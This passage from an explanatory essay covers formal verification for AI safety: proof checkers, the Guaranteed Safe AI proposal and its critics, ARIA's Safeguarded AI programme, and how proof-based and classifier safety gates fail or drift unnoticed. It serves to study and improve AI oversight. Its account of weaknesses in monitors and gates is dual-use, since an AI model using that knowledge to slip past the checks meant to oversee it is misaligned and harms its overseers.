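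People then only have to trust the checker, which is short enough to examine closely or even to prove correct. But a proof with millions of cases has a very long record, and exact fractions are slow to compute with. The checker also confirms a statement about the network as written, so the deployed program can still make rounding errors.

### Sampling, memory and tools

A language model's behaviour also depends on settings outside its weights, such as the temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more or less probable. If two tokens have probabilities of 99% and 1%, doubling the temperature raises the second to about 9%, so a bound calculated at one temperature doesn't hold at another.

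Many systems also add search results or notes from earlier conversations to the prompt. A bound for the original prompt doesn't cover the longer one, and an outsider may have written part of the added text.

When a model can use tools, the harm it causes depends on other programs. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a 2024 post by Andrew Dickson, gives an example from ordinary software. We can prove that a program never writes outside its own memory, because the proof concerns only that program. It is much harder to prove that its harmless-looking requests never trigger an unknown bug in a database server on the internet. We would have to describe that bug, or have the code of every server the program might contact.

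### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes including the system's surroundings in the proof. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its environment, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification within the world model.

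Scrivens's robot fits this description on a small scale. Its world model is the simulated arena, its specification is that the robot stays out of the obstacles, and the ball gate is the verifier. The world model and specification are much harder to write for the real world.

Dickson argues that nobody can write a world model accurate enough for the most serious threats. As an example of what formal verification achieves today, he cites the computer that helped land NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers proved properties of the computer's internal design, but not that the landing would succeed or that no transistor would fail. He argues that to predict whether a new virus would harm people, we would need to simulate a whole human body and measure its initial state in detail.

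He adds that even a correct proof doesn't show that the deployed system is the one it describes. A customer who receives a proof about a DNA synthesis machine can't easily tell whether the machine in front of her matches the one in the proof. If the proof is about a chatbot on a company's servers, she can't inspect the machine at all.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) replies that a world model can be reliable without being exact. If we can prove that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, we don't need to know its exact value. The model only has to include everything that could happen, even if it also includes things that couldn't. This is the same idea as the relaxations used to verify networks, applied to the environment.

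It also has the same drawback. Suppose we know each obstacle's position in the robot's arena only to within 0.1. The guaranteed margin falls from 0.326 to 0.226, and the radius from 0.0073 to 0.0051. If the uncertainty exceeds 0.326, we can't certify any ball. A world model that allows for enough uncertainty to be trustworthy may therefore be too loose to prove anything useful.

Ammann's answer on viruses illustrates this trade-off. She suggests modelling each pair of viral and cell-surface proteins to check whether any viral protein can help the virus enter a human cell. If none can, the virus can't infect people, so nobody has to simulate a body. But the check would also reject some useful gene therapies. By contrast, Hatfield-Dodds argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proposals to predict the effects of DNA would require something like a thousand years of progress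 in microbiology.

Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, offers a simpler design in the comments on Ammann's post. A DNA synthesis machine would make only sequences on an approved list, so the proof would concern the machine and not human biology. A biosafety board would still have to draw up the list, and the machine would need protection against tampering. Omohundro agrees that verifying large transformers directly is unlikely to be practical. He would let the model compute freely but require it to provide a proof with each solution. A separate gatekeeper would check the proof before the solution could take effect.

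The defenders also limit their claims. Agustin Martinez Suñe points out that a specification can set a maximum probability of harm, so the approach doesn't have to guarantee a failure rate of zero. Ammann considers it a poor fit for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. She sees better prospects in fields such as electricity grids and supply chains, where the science is well understood.

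She would also monitor the system while it runs and switch to a simpler, trusted controller if the observations no longer match the world model. The proof would then only need to cover a short period at a time, during which the simpler controller can still bring the system back to safety. One critic in the discussion objects that monitoring would be pointless if we had a guarantee. But the guarantee depends on the world model, and monitoring tests whether that model still fits. Monitoring can detect a mismatch only in things the system measures, and it helps only if it does so early enough for the simpler controller to work.

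### The UK programme in 2026

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, supports this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple originally led. In *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme's thesis, Ammann writes that the 2024 original aimed to show that frontier AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields.

ARIA has since stopped selecting a team to develop the machine-learning capabilities the programme needed (ARIA, 2025). The organisers thought they would probably reject every applicant, and they expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of these capabilities soon anyway. They expanded the work on tools for building models and checking proofs instead.

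Ammann is now programme director. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme is moving towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. ARIA is also putting £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for production software and hardware. Their targets range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. ARIA reviews further proposals every quarter while its call is open.

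Programs and circuits already have exact descriptions, so these projects avoid much of the difficulty of modelling the world. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to build verified software but doesn't think this can replace work on the safety of AI itself. The projects could make the systems around a model more secure without proving anything about the model's answers.

### How each kind of gate fails

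If someone adds a fourth obstacle to the robot's arena, the ball gate still accepts the same weights, because it measures only their distance from the centre. Its stated false acceptance rate is still zero, and nothing in its output shows that the certificate no longer covers the arena. The same happens if an engineer switches to a less accurate library.

A classifier gate has a known error rate from the start, so its developers have a reason to keep measuring it. The rate drifts when conditions change, and labelled samples can reveal the drift. A change in the share of refused requests may give an earlier warning without labels. But both methods can miss attacks that look like ordinary traffic.

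Developers can audit a ball gate in the same way, by running the oracle on a random sample of accepted changes. A single unsafe change in the sample shows that the proof or one of its assumptions is wrong. If the gate's failure rate has risen from zero to 1%, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. A rise in a classifier's error rate from 1% to 2% is harder to detect, because 300 checks would find six errors on average at the new rate but would still find six or more about 8% of the time at the old one.

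A stated error rate of zero makes this audit look unnecessary, so people may skip it. Scrivens apparently didn't run one in his Qwen experiments.

A program can also test some of a certificate's assumptions. Before using the robot's certificate, it could check that the number format, software version and obstacle positions match those the certificate assumes, and that the starting point is on the checked list. If any check fails, it could send the case to the oracle. These tests cover only the conditions that someone thought to include, and they can't show that L is large enough. A classifier's main assumption, that new cases resemble its test data, is much harder to break down into checks like these.
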